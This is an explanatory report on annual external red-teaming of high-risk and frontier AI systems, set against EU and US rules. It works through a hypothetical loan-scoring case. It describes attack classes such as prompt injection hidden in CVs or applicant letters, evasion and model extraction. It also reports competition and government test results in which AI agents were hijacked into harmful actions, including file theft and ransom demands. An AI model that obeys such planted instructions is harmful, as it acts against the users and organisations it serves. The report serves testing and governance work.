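# Annual external red-teaming of high-risk AI systems: scope, reporting and confidentiality

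## Red-teaming, audits and high-risk systems: the basic terms

Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it, as an adversary or a careless user might, to find out how it fails. The members of an external red team do not work for the organisation that built or runs the system. Organisations whose AI systems could do serious harm increasingly hire such teams or give them access, sometimes every year. The work usually produces a confidential technical report and a short executive summary for people who cannot see the full report.

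No single standard defines an "annual external red-team exercise", and people use this and similar phrases for work that differs in who does the testing, what they test and which rules apply. *Annual Red Team*, an undated compliance guide for companies under the EU's AI Act, describes exercises by people who took no part in developing the system but who could be employees from another department. Large European financial firms undergo threat-led penetration tests, in which testers use intelligence about likely attackers to attack live systems. Illinois will require the biggest AI developers to hire an outsider every year, but, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, that outsider audits compliance and need not attack anything. ISO/IEC, the joint effort of two international standards bodies, registered a project on AI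 red-teaming in April 2025 whose scope includes terminology, planning and reporting, but registration comes well before a standard is published.

### From war games to AI

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in "red-teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) dates the US military's formal use of "red team" to the 1960s. After the September 11 attacks, the Pentagon set up red-team units and a school at Fort Leavenworth, where officers learned to challenge their own side's assumptions. These practices were meant to keep people from agreeing with each other too quickly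 and did not involve breaking into anything.

Computer security adopted the attacking half of the idea. In the 1980s the National Security Agency began using independent evaluators to simulate attacks on classified systems, and in the 1990s companies could hire "tiger teams" for similar work. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) then proposed red-teaming for AI, but did not settle what skills the attackers would need. Its definition allowed a red team to consist of the organisation's own members, so the term alone does not mean that the team is external.

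According to Majumdar and colleagues, few AI researchers without a military or security background knew the term "red-teaming" when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. A 2023 US presidential order required developers to share the results of their red-team safety tests. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) records that the government has since rescinded the order. The British online-safety regulator Ofcom found in *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024) that by July 2024 every major model developer said it did some form of red-teaming.

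Ofcom describes red-teaming as entering a series of prompts into a generative model to see whether it produces harmful content. This description fits chatbots, but it fits poorly with software that reads medical scans or scores loan applications, which may not take prompts. Majumdar and colleagues report a looser working definition of red-teaming as structured testing to find flaws in AI systems, usually in a controlled setting and with the developer's cooperation. They criticize most current work for testing only the model and ignoring the people, procedures and other software around it.

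There is some evidence for the complaint. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) compared 99 papers on AI red-teaming with 69 on red-teaming in computer security. The red team exploited an AI component in every AI paper and in none of the security papers. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, in which security testers agree on rules of engagement covering targets, permitted methods, limits, legal protection and reporting. Published papers are an imperfect guide to paid work, much of which nobody writes up. Still, a real attacker goes for the weakest part of a system, whether or not that part contains AI, and two professions that each test only half the system will miss vulnerabilities.

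### Red-teaming beside other kinds of test

Suppose a company sells software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates, and an employer uses it to decide whom to interview. People could examine that product in at least six ways.

| Exercise | Question | What it could look like here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red-team exercise | Can someone make the system fail? | Testers hide instructions in the text of a CV and see whether the software ranks it first |
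| Penetration test | Can an intruder get into the computers? | Testers try to reach the database that stores the applications |
| Benchmark evaluation | How does the system score on a fixed set of tasks? | Testers run the same 5,000 CVs through this product and its rivals |
| Compliance audit | Did the company follow the rules? | An auditor checks that the company kept the records and held the reviews that its policy prescribes |
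| Bug bounty | What can strangers find? | The company pays anyone who reports a way to manipulate the ranking |
| Conformity assessment | Does the product meet the legal requirements for sale? | The developer checks the software against the AI Act before selling it |

Penetration testing is the practice most similar to red-teaming. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* distinguishes the two by their starting point. Penetration testers look for vulnerabilities in a computer system, whereas red-teamers first model an attacker and then work out what that attacker would try. Practitioners don't always follow this distinction; threat-led penetration testing, for example, also starts from an attacker. A more practical difference is how easily the findings can be fixed. Developers can often fix an ordinary software vulnerability with a small change to the code, but many well-known AI weaknesses have no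 known fix, as Sinha and colleagues point out; researchers have studied images altered to fool image classifiers for over a decade and made little progress. An attack that an AI red team documents may therefore still work long after the report is finished.

A benchmark puts the same questions to every system. Ofcom's example is one that the industry group MLCommons released in a trial version in April 2024, with more than 43,000 prompts in 13 categories of harm. Software grades the answers and gives each model a score, so anyone can compare the models. Red-teamers adapt their tests to what they find, which makes their results harder to compare. If they notice that misspelling a forbidden word gets it past a filter, for example, they can concentrate on misspellings. Two exercises therefore rarely measure the same thing, whether they take place at different companies or at the same company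 in successive years. Fewer findings this year could mean that the system is more robust, that the testers had less time, or that they were less skilled.

The distinction between red-teaming and auditing is the most important one for reading published reports. An auditor checks whether an organisation followed the rules, while a red team tests whether the system can be made to fail. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors under the Illinois law must judge a developer's "substantial compliance" and assess its internal controls. A developer could do well on both counts in the same month that a red team gets its model to behave dangerously, because the developer may have followed every procedure and the procedures may be inadequate. A system can also withstand every attack even though its owner's paperwork is poor. An auditor may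 well check that the developer carried out the tests it had promised, but can do so without forming a view on how the model performed.

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. Because participants aren't assigned a scope to cover, a year without reports could mean either that there was nothing to find or that nobody competent looked. Some researchers want separate bounties for AI flaws, with their own rules. Sinha and colleagues oppose the split, arguing that attackers don't sort flaws into AI problems and software problems.

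### High-risk systems

The term "high-risk AI system" ordinarily means a system whose failure can seriously harm people's safety or rights. EU law defines the term more narrowly, and the conformity assessment in the table depends on that legal definition. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out two ways a system can qualify as high-risk.

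One route to high-risk status is through product safety law. An AI system qualifies if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of such a product, and those laws require a third-party conformity assessment. Medical devices are the main case. Industry associations lobbied for separate treatment during the 2026 revision of the Act but did not get it, the law firm Taylor Wessing reports in *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. Only a narrow group of devices that manufacturers may certify themselves can fall outside the high-risk category. The revision did narrow what counts as a safety component, excluding software that only adds convenience or improves performance, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

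The other way a system can count as high-risk is through its use. *Annex III* of the EU AI Act lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration, and courts and elections. Within these areas it lists specific uses, such as ranking job candidates, monitoring for cheating in exams, sorting emergency patients and helping to examine asylum claims. It includes credit scoring but not the detection of financial fraud.

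However, the amended text, which Eduverse reprints in *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk because, for instance, it performs only a narrow procedural task. The developer makes that judgement itself, and must document it and register the system. Systems that profile individuals cannot use the exemption, and the ranking software above probably could not either. In a similar case, the European Commission reasoned that a system is not exempt if its recommendations directly affect which candidates reach employers.

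Conformity assessment means demonstrating that a high-risk system meets the requirements of the EU AI Act. *Article 43* of the Act prescribes internal control for seven of the eight areas in Annex III, all except biometrics, so the developer of the ranking software assesses its own product. Assessment by outside inspectors, which the Act calls "notified bodies", is more likely for medical devices. However, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that made the 2026 revision, confirms that manufacturers may rely on harmonised technical standards instead wherever the product law gives them that choice. Neither kind of assessment requires the assessor to act as an attacker would.

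### Frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, able to write code, summarise a contract and discuss chemistry. Lawmakers define these models by the computing power used to train them because it is easier to measure than capability. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), California's definition covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The EU's nearest term is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", and its threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*. Developers above the EU threshold may argue that their model poses no such risk. Computing power is only a proxy for capability, since a developer with more efficient methods could build an equally capable model and stay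 below either threshold.

"High-risk" describes what a system is used for, while "frontier" describes what a model can do. A small program that scores loan applicants is high-risk, but a far more capable chatbot used to plan holidays is not. The two terms also concern different harms. The frontier AI laws in Illinois, California and New York share a nearly identical definition of "catastrophic risk", which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) summarises as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage. Software that wrongly rejects ten thousand job applicants falls far short of that definition, but it is the kind of system the EU's high-risk rules are meant to cover.

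Different parties supervise and test AI systems. In the EU, the Commission alone oversees general-purpose models, while national authorities oversee most high-risk systems. *Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires adversarial testing of models with systemic risk, and *Recital 114* allows either the developer's own staff or independent outsiders to do it. Government bodies also test frontier models. Ofcom mentions the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, which red-teams models and probes the safeguards companies put on them.

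The two categories can overlap in one product. If the ranking software runs on a frontier model, specialists may have spent weeks trying to get weapons advice out of that model without anyone testing whether a sentence hidden in a CV can change the ranking.

### The parties and what they want to know

Five parties have a stake in a test. The developer (the "provider" in the AI Act) wants to learn about failures before anyone else does. It also wants to reassure people. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* notes that red-teaming eases the fears of the public, governments and investors, and that companies advertise new products as red-teamed. These aims conflict, because the developer learns more from a long list of findings, but a short list is more reassuring.

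The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as the employer in the example. It wants to know whether the product will fail with its own applicants and overworked recruiters, and how to prevent that. A general statement that testers examined the model doesn't help it much.

Testers want access, enough time, and some assurance that nobody will prosecute them. Ofcom notes, for example, that UK law makes it a crime to possess or make child sexual abuse material, so firms cannot directly test whether a model will produce it.

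Regulators want to know whether a company has met its duties and, if possible, how it compares with others. Red-teaming provides limited evidence of either. Ofcom found no industry standard for judging an exercise, and RAND's *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks* describes the method as one tool among several and "not a governance mechanism in itself".

The affected public is distinct from the users. A recruiter uses the ranking software, but it affects the applicant, who did not choose it and may not know it exists. The applicant would like to know whether the software can go wrong in a way that makes someone miss out on an interview, and whether anybody has fixed the problem.

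## What an external exercise covers and what it leaves out

Much of the work in an external exercise comes before the attacks. The organisation and the testers have to agree which attackers and failures to consider, what the testers may do, and how much of the system they may see. The testers then attack the system, and each finding is rated for severity. If the agreement provides for it, the system is retested after the fixes.

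A hypothetical lender offers personal loans and has developed a scoring model that rates every application. The software decides clear cases automatically, and about one application in five goes to a case officer. For these, an assistant that runs on a language model summarises the applicant's payslips, bank statements and letters on one page and recommends a decision. The lender wrote the assistant's instructions but rents the language model from a supplier. It voluntarily hires an outside red team every year.

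### The threat model

A threat model describes who might make a system fail, how they might do it and what would happen as a result. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) lists the five parts that Microsoft's internal red team uses: the system, the actor, the methods, the weakness those methods exploit, and the impact. The actor can be an ordinary user who means no harm. The team advises choosing the impact first and then working back to the ways someone could cause it, because this is more likely to find failures that matter outside the test.

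The lender might start by considering loans to people who cannot repay them. A fraudster could cause such loans by forging documents, and a broker could do so by submitting hundreds of applications and learning which answers raise the score. Sinha and colleagues complain that AI red teams often skip this kind of analysis and overlook easier routes to the same end. For example, a team might coax a chatbot into revealing something that a web search would turn up. The lender's testers should check whether a forged payslip is enough to get a loan before they spend a week on the language model.

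Who draws up the threat model affects what the testers find. OpenAI pairs each area of testing with a hypothesis about who could harm whom, and how. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) write in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that company staff generally set the first priorities, because they have seen the model's early results. Outside experts then narrow or extend those priorities. This saves time, but the outside experts may work mostly on risks the developer already had in mind.

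### Rules of engagement

The two sides turn the threat model into permissions and duties in the rules of engagement. Sinha and colleagues list what each side owes the other. The host organisation states the scope and the evidence it wants, gives good-faith testers legal protection, and lets them publish flaws after a grace period. The testers contribute their experience, stay within the agreed limits and put the host's goals first. They also settle who will warn other companies affected by a flaw.

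One of those companies is the lender's language model supplier, which could cause difficulties before the test starts. According to Sinha and colleagues, the usage policies of leading AI providers often don't protect good-faith security research. Even if the lender promises not to sue its testers, it can't waive the supplier's terms.

Testers' permissions should also match the attacker they are imitating. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes specifying the team, resources and permitted attacks for each type of adversary. To imitate the most capable attackers, testers would receive insider passwords, physical access to facilities and the kind of network access that an undiscovered software flaw would provide. That way, they don't spend weeks on a break-in that a well-funded state could probably manage. Testers working for a lender that mainly worries about dishonest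 brokers need much less access.

The same agenda recommends that deadlines for fixes be agreed before testing begins, such as two weeks for urgent flaws and four for high-priority ones. It also recommends a rule for weaknesses that testers notice but fail to exploit. These are easy to leave out of the results because nobody has shown that they can be exploited, but a real attacker isn't bound by the testers' schedule and may succeed where they ran out of time.

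The testers' instructions and tools narrow the work further. At OpenAI, people looking for unknown risks often get open-ended instructions, while more structured campaigns may prescribe the topics, the threat models and the format for results. Ahmad and colleagues note that a programming interface lets testers run many prompts automatically, whereas the finished product is closer to what users will experience.

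### Access and time

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides testers' access into what they can do with a model, what they know about it and how long they have to test it.

With black-box access, testers can send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access also lets them work with the internals in limited ways, such as seeing the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word or training the model further on their own data. White-box access lets them see and alter all the internal calculations. The difference matters because testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and those who can look inside a model sometimes find dangerous behaviour that they had not seen in its outputs. Deeper access also makes it easier to steal trade secrets or reconstruct parts of the model. Charnock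 and colleagues think developers can reduce this risk by keeping the model on their own servers and giving testers a controlled connection.

"Grey-box" sometimes means access to some of a model's internals. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which concerns investigations after an incident, it means access to logs, the instructions in force and records of an AI agent's actions, with no view inside the model. A company that deploys another firm's model typically has this kind of access. The term "grey-box testing" alone therefore doesn't tell readers whether the testers saw any of the model's internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, for source code, training data and internal test results. It reports that outsiders often get only black-box access to frontier systems, and that the developer decides how much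 access to give.

The results also depend on which version of the system is tested. Testing a model without its safeguards shows what the safeguards will need to prevent, but the results may be out of date by the time of release. Testing the released product shows most accurately what users face, but by then they are already exposed to any flaws. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the right version depends on the purpose of the campaign. The lender's system is already in use, so its testers can examine the deployed version.

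The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had one week. According to Charnock and colleagues, testers with three weeks or less can often find only obvious vulnerabilities, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Their figures are for testing dangerous capabilities in frontier models, so they are only a rough guide to the time needed to test a credit-scoring system.

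The lender and its testers agree on these terms:

| Item | Terms of the invented exercise |
| --- | --- |
| Team and time | Four testers for 20 working days, plus a three-day retest eight weeks later |
| In scope | The scoring model, the assistant, document uploads, the data feed from the credit bureau and the case officers' screen |
| Setting | A full copy of the system, with fictitious applicants |
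| Access | Documentation, the assistant's instructions, logs and unlimited queries, but no training data and no view inside either model |
| Staff | A half-day session with six case officers who have volunteered |
| Excluded | The supplier's language model in itself, discrimination between groups, effects over months, any deception of staff outside the session, and the handling of complaints |

### Attacks, ratings and retests

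Testers can attack by hand, with software or with both. They often find a few successful attacks by hand, then use software to generate hundreds of variations. Automation also helps because the same attack on a language model may fail once and succeed the next time. Repeating it lets testers estimate how often it succeeds.

The attacks do not need to be sophisticated. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic techniques often worked as well as mathematical methods that require full access to a model, and sometimes better. One image-reading model, for instance, was much easier to mislead through pictures than through typed text. In another operation, the team extracted private user data by combining several simple weaknesses in one product, all of which could be exploited without access to the model's internals.

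Rating the findings is harder than in ordinary computer security. A conventional software flaw usually behaves the same way every time, and engineers can explain it. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that when a model produces a harmful answer, testers may not know how likely it is to recur, why it happened, or whether everyone would consider it harmful. OpenAI asks its testers to record the prompt and response, the type of problem, a risk level and their reasons for that rating.

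Some tools now rate severity automatically. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes one that also matches findings to three widely used frameworks, from the security foundation OWASP, the non-profit MITRE and the US standards agency NIST. In a trial on Meta's Llama Scout model, the tool gave its top score to an attack that got the model to play an invented safety researcher. That score applies to the model alone. The same weakness could be trivial in a product that only sorts mail and very serious in one that can move money.

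A fix then needs a retest. The simplest method is to repeat the original attack, which is often enough for ordinary software. With a language model, it may show only that the developer has blocked one wording. Sinha and colleagues recommend treating a weakness with no known remedy as a class and each working attack as an instance of it. The lender's three-day retest leaves only a little time to try new variations. Microsoft used several rounds of attack and repair on its Phi-3 models, and its team warns that a repair can introduce new risks.

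### Five groups of scenarios

The compliance guide *Annual Red Team* recommends five groups of scenarios for high-risk systems, starting with corruption of a data source. At the lender, testers would alter records in the copied credit bureau feed and check whether the scores changed and whether anything triggered an alert. The guide counts a change that triggers no alert as a critical finding, which the company must fix immediately.

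Another group concerns operators who trust the system too much. Testers feed wrong recommendations to the people supervising the system and count how many they approve. The lender has provided six volunteers for half a day. Volunteers who know they are being watched will probably read the files more carefully than usual, so a good result wouldn't prove much, though a bad one would be more informative.

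In tests for extraction of personal data, the red team checks whether a user can get information they shouldn't have by questioning a model, such as another applicant's bank statement. To test for resource exhaustion, the team submits inputs that demand as much computation as possible and sees whether one user can slow the service for everyone else.

The last group is tampering through infrastructure, settings or suppliers. Microsoft's team found an example in a video-processing application that used an outdated version of a common software component. An attacker could have reached the company's internal resources with a specially made video file. The developers updated the component and isolated it from the network. Bullwinkel and colleagues include the case to show that AI products also have ordinary security flaws.

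The guide has no named author, so we compare its list with others. Bullwinkel and colleagues name evasion, prompt injection and denial of service among the attacks covered by MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Of these, the guide has a group only for denial of service. Evasion means adjusting an input until the model makes an error, and prompt injection means getting a language model to follow an attacker's instructions, for example by hiding them in a document. Sinha and colleagues also list model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it.

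The guide fills part of this gap for financial firms under DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, by recommending that their test scenarios include attempts to manipulate credit scores. It names prompt injection and model extraction only in its advice for large financial firms that must undergo threat-led penetration testing. A smaller lender that followed only the guide's general advice might therefore never test whether its assistant would follow instructions in an applicant's letter. The attacks that Bullwinkel and colleagues take from ATLAS, however, include nothing like the guide's scenario about trusting operators. A red team would do better to use several lists and check them against its own threat model.

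### What documented programmes have found

OpenAI has used external red teams since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. Testers of that system found that indirect descriptions could get sexual content past its defences, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before release. Testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked to. In response, OpenAI added safeguards and a test that detects departures from the approved voice. Ahmad and colleagues consider turning findings into repeatable tests one of the main benefits of external red-teaming. Human red-teaming is expensive, but a company can rerun an automated test on every new version.

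This account is OpenAI's description of its own programme. It gives examples of success but omits the total number of findings, the share that OpenAI fixed, and any failure rates. It shows that outsiders found problems OpenAI had not anticipated, but readers cannot judge from it how many others they missed.

Microsoft's published record is broader but comes from an internal team. By October 2024, the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. The team began in 2018 by testing for conventional security flaws and attacks on older kinds of machine learning, and later spent a growing share of its time on harmful content. In one operation, it built a voice system that could carry out a scam by itself, to see how persuasive the model would be. In another, it tested how chatbots responded to people in distress, which required advice from psychologists, sociologists and doctors.

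The team also found that language models could grade simple outputs, such as hate speech, but were unreliable in specialised fields such as medicine. Microsoft has since concluded that its own staff can't cover everything, because many serious failures can be recognised only by someone who knows a particular language, region or field. Its July 2026 post, *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, announces a network of outside specialists and gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents, but reports no test results yet. The lender may have the same problem if applicants send letters in languages that none of its four testers can read.

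The best numbers come from a public competition on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. The lender's assistant faces this risk whenever it opens an applicant's letter. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which helped with the analysis, summarises the competition in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) give the full account in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*.

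Gray Swan, a security company, hosted the competition with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models acting as agents in simulated tasks, which involved shopping, handling emails, writing code or operating web pages. Each participant controlled one piece of outside content and knew which harmful action to bring about, but not which model they were attacking. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the action and its final answer gave the user no sign that anything was wrong.

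They succeeded in 8,648 of 271,588 attempts, about 3%, and at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably safer. Attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while attacks that worked on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

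A few skilled people had a disproportionate effect. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of attacks that worked widely, and four of these each came from a single participant. This is a concern for anyone who hires a team of four, because whether the team includes one of these people could affect the findings more than an extra week of testing.

Dziemian and colleagues call the rates an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because participants saw the whole preceding conversation, which a real attacker seldom could. But each attack had to work in a single exchange, so the study did not measure what an attacker could achieve over several. The researchers warn against treating the rates as measures of security in actual use, while CAISI suggests that comparing models this way can help customers choose between them. Both positions are reasonable. The ranking of the models stayed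 fairly stable throughout the competition, and it is better evidence than any single rate.

The models in that competition are no longer the newest. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated the event several times, most recently in August 2026. Gray Swan has also organised a bug bounty against agents as companies deploy them, with the surrounding software in place. This setting is closer to the lender's situation than a simulated task is.

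### How a narrow scope improves the result

Organisations can get better results by testing less, without making a system safer. One way is to use only known attacks. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests on agents that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024). The model resisted most of the attacks in a public test suite. CAISI and its British counterpart then used one set of tasks to develop attacks for this model, and tried them on tasks they had set aside. The attacks' success rate rose from 11% to 81%.

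An exercise can also miss weaknesses by trying each attack only once. CAISI repeated a set of attacks 25 times each and found that more of them eventually worked. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes more recent figures that show the same effect for 15 attempts. An exercise can also miss weaknesses by testing the wrong route of attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports separate results for attacks typed directly into the chat and attacks hidden in material the model reads.

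| Change in the test | Model | Narrower test | Wider test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New attacks instead of known ones (CAISI) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 81% |
| 25 attempts instead of one (CAISI) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 80% |
| 15 attempts instead of one (Schneier) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| 15 attempts instead of one (Schneier) | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Hidden instead of direct attacks (TechRepublic) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% | 3.77% |

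The percentages are attack success rates. The last row compares two different sets of attacks, so the entry point may not explain the whole difference. But a company that tested only the chat window could truthfully report a failure rate about 75 times lower than the one for hidden instructions. The lender's team could make the same mistake by testing only what case officers type and not what applicants upload.

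Results for the same model also vary with the measure used. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of all attempts in the competition, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted, or 35%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports another Gray Swan test, in which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time and an attacker with 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time. Each figure is valid, but the last is the most relevant when a fraudster can submit a hundred loan applications under different names.

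Averages can also hide the worst outcomes. The 57% in the table is CAISI's average for five tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's largest files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. The rates for individual tasks varied widely, and the rate for stealing files was low. CAISI argues that a low rate is no reason to ignore an attack with such serious consequences. If testers add enough harmless scenarios that the system handles well, the average will improve while the dangerous attack remains just as likely to succeed.

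### What exercises usually leave out

Red-teamers generally aim to cover every way a system could cause harm, which *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) calls its "harm surface", but they run out of time, access or permission long before they finish. Some omissions are accidental, while others follow from the method.

Discrimination between groups is the clearest gap. None of the five scenario groups in *Annual Red Team* covers it. OpenAI's list of possible test areas includes whether a model is biased when used to make credit decisions, but an attacker's methods are poorly suited to finding out. A red team looks for a single failure, whereas discrimination may be visible only across thousands of decisions that each look defensible. To test an image generator for gender bias, Microsoft's team wrote prompts about people such as a secretary and a boss without mentioning their sex,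 generated 50 images for each prompt and labelled them by hand.

Doing the same for loans would require many realistic applications and information about each applicant's group, which the lender may not have. The lender's testers have fictitious applicants and no training data. They could show that changing a postcode lowers one person's score, but not how often this happens or whom it affects. A separate statistical test could show both. Without one, the lender could pass its red-team exercise even if its scoring model rejected applicants from one ethnic group far more often than applicants from another with the same repayment record.

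Harms that develop slowly are difficult to catch in 20 days. An applicant refused a loan cannot show that they would have repaid it. If the lender later retrains its model on the loans it did make, the training data will not include such people, and the model may keep refusing others like them. Case officers may check the assistant's work carefully in the first month and hardly at all by the tenth. The system also changes, and Ahmad and colleagues warn that earlier findings may no longer apply after an update.

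Suppliers' models often fall outside the scope because the customer has no right to inspect their internals. The lender can give its testers logs and instructions, but it does not have the language model's weights or training data. Leaving the model out of the test does not remove the risk. The competition showed that some attacks work on models from several companies, so a criminal could develop one elsewhere and use it against the lender's assistant. If the supplier replaces the model a month after the test, the results will describe an assistant the lender no longer uses.

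Finally, whether a wrong recommendation harms an applicant depends on the organisation around the system: how many files an officer has to finish in a day, whether managers question officers who overrule the assistant, and what happens when someone complains. The half-day session will reveal little about any of this, and the lender has excluded complaints altogether. Testers can establish that the assistant sometimes recommends the wrong decision, and they will report any way they find to corrupt the bureau feed, but they will not ask how long a wrongly rejected applicant would have to wait for a person to review the file again.

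## Who requires outside testing, and whether a year is the right interval

The hypothetical lender hires its red team by choice. EU law will soon require its scoring software to withstand attacks, but will let the lender decide who tests it and how often. Illinois will require a yearly outside check, but only of the largest AI developers, and by an auditor rather than a red team. Other commitments to outside checks come from a voluntary EU code, companies' own policies and the White House Accord, a set of pledges that AI companies made in September 2026.

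| Source | Force | Covers | Outsider's role | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Law, from December 2027 or August 2028 | High-risk systems | Inspector, for some systems only | None stated |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Evaluator, with two exceptions | Across the model's life |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, audits from January 2028 | The largest frontier developers | Compliance auditor | Yearly |
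| White House Accord | Voluntary | Six companies | "External auditor" | None stated |
| Company policies | Voluntary | The company's own models | Evaluator, where "appropriate" or "feasible" | None stated |
| *Annual Red Team* | Guidance | High-risk systems | Attacker, possibly from another department | Yearly |

### EU law on high-risk systems

The European Commission's *Article 15*, the AI Act's provision on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Developers must guard, where appropriate, against attacks that include corrupted training data, tampered components, inputs designed to cause errors and attacks on confidentiality. A red team could try all of these, but the article does not prescribe how to test a system. It mentions neither outside testers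 nor a yearly test, so a developer that relied on its own engineers could comply.

The European Commission's *Article 9*, on risk management, requires developers to test a high-risk system before they sell it or put it into service, and during development as appropriate. They must also keep reviewing its risks throughout its life, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Again, the text does not specify an outside tester or an interval. It does require developers to choose their metrics and probability thresholds before testing, which suits a benchmark better than a red team that changes its methods as it learns. The lender could set a threshold in advance, such as one successful hidden instruction per 1,000 attempts, and still let the testers choose their attacks.

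Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of resilience but does not specify how much is enough, leaving the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the provisions. Because the required level is undefined, a developer can pass a weak test of its own design, and an outsider who runs a harder test has no official pass mark for judging the result.

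Outsiders have a larger role where a notified body assesses the system. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the body can demand further tests, and if the developer's tests don't satisfy it, it must run its own where appropriate. When all other reasonable means of checking have failed, it can get access to the trained model and its parameters, which is more than outside testers usually get. Afterwards it carries out "periodic audits", but the annex does not specify how often. This procedure applies to some biometric systems. The powers to demand tests and inspect the model also apply to medical devices and other products whose own safety laws bring in a notified body, but not to credit scoring.

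Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a developer to repeat the conformity assessment after substantially modifying a system. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the developer planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. If the lender's scoring model qualified as such a system, the lender could retrain it every month under a plan written at the start without ever repeating the assessment.

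None of these high-risk rules applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, extended the deadlines, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. From December 2027, the lender could use a red-team exercise to help show that it meets Article 15, but hiring outsiders will still be optional.

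### The EU code for general-purpose models

The EU's code of practice is stricter about outside testing. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Commission released it in July 2025 as a voluntary aid to complying with the AI Act. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, not to AI systems, so it may cover the company that supplies the lender's language model but not the lender.

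Companies that sign the code must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" assess their models, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes from an appendix. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, summarises the conditions. Evaluators need relevant technical expertise and must follow strict security and confidentiality protocols. Developers must give them adequate access, which can include the model's internal activations, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. Developers are exempt if the model is already proven comparably safe, or if they cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts.

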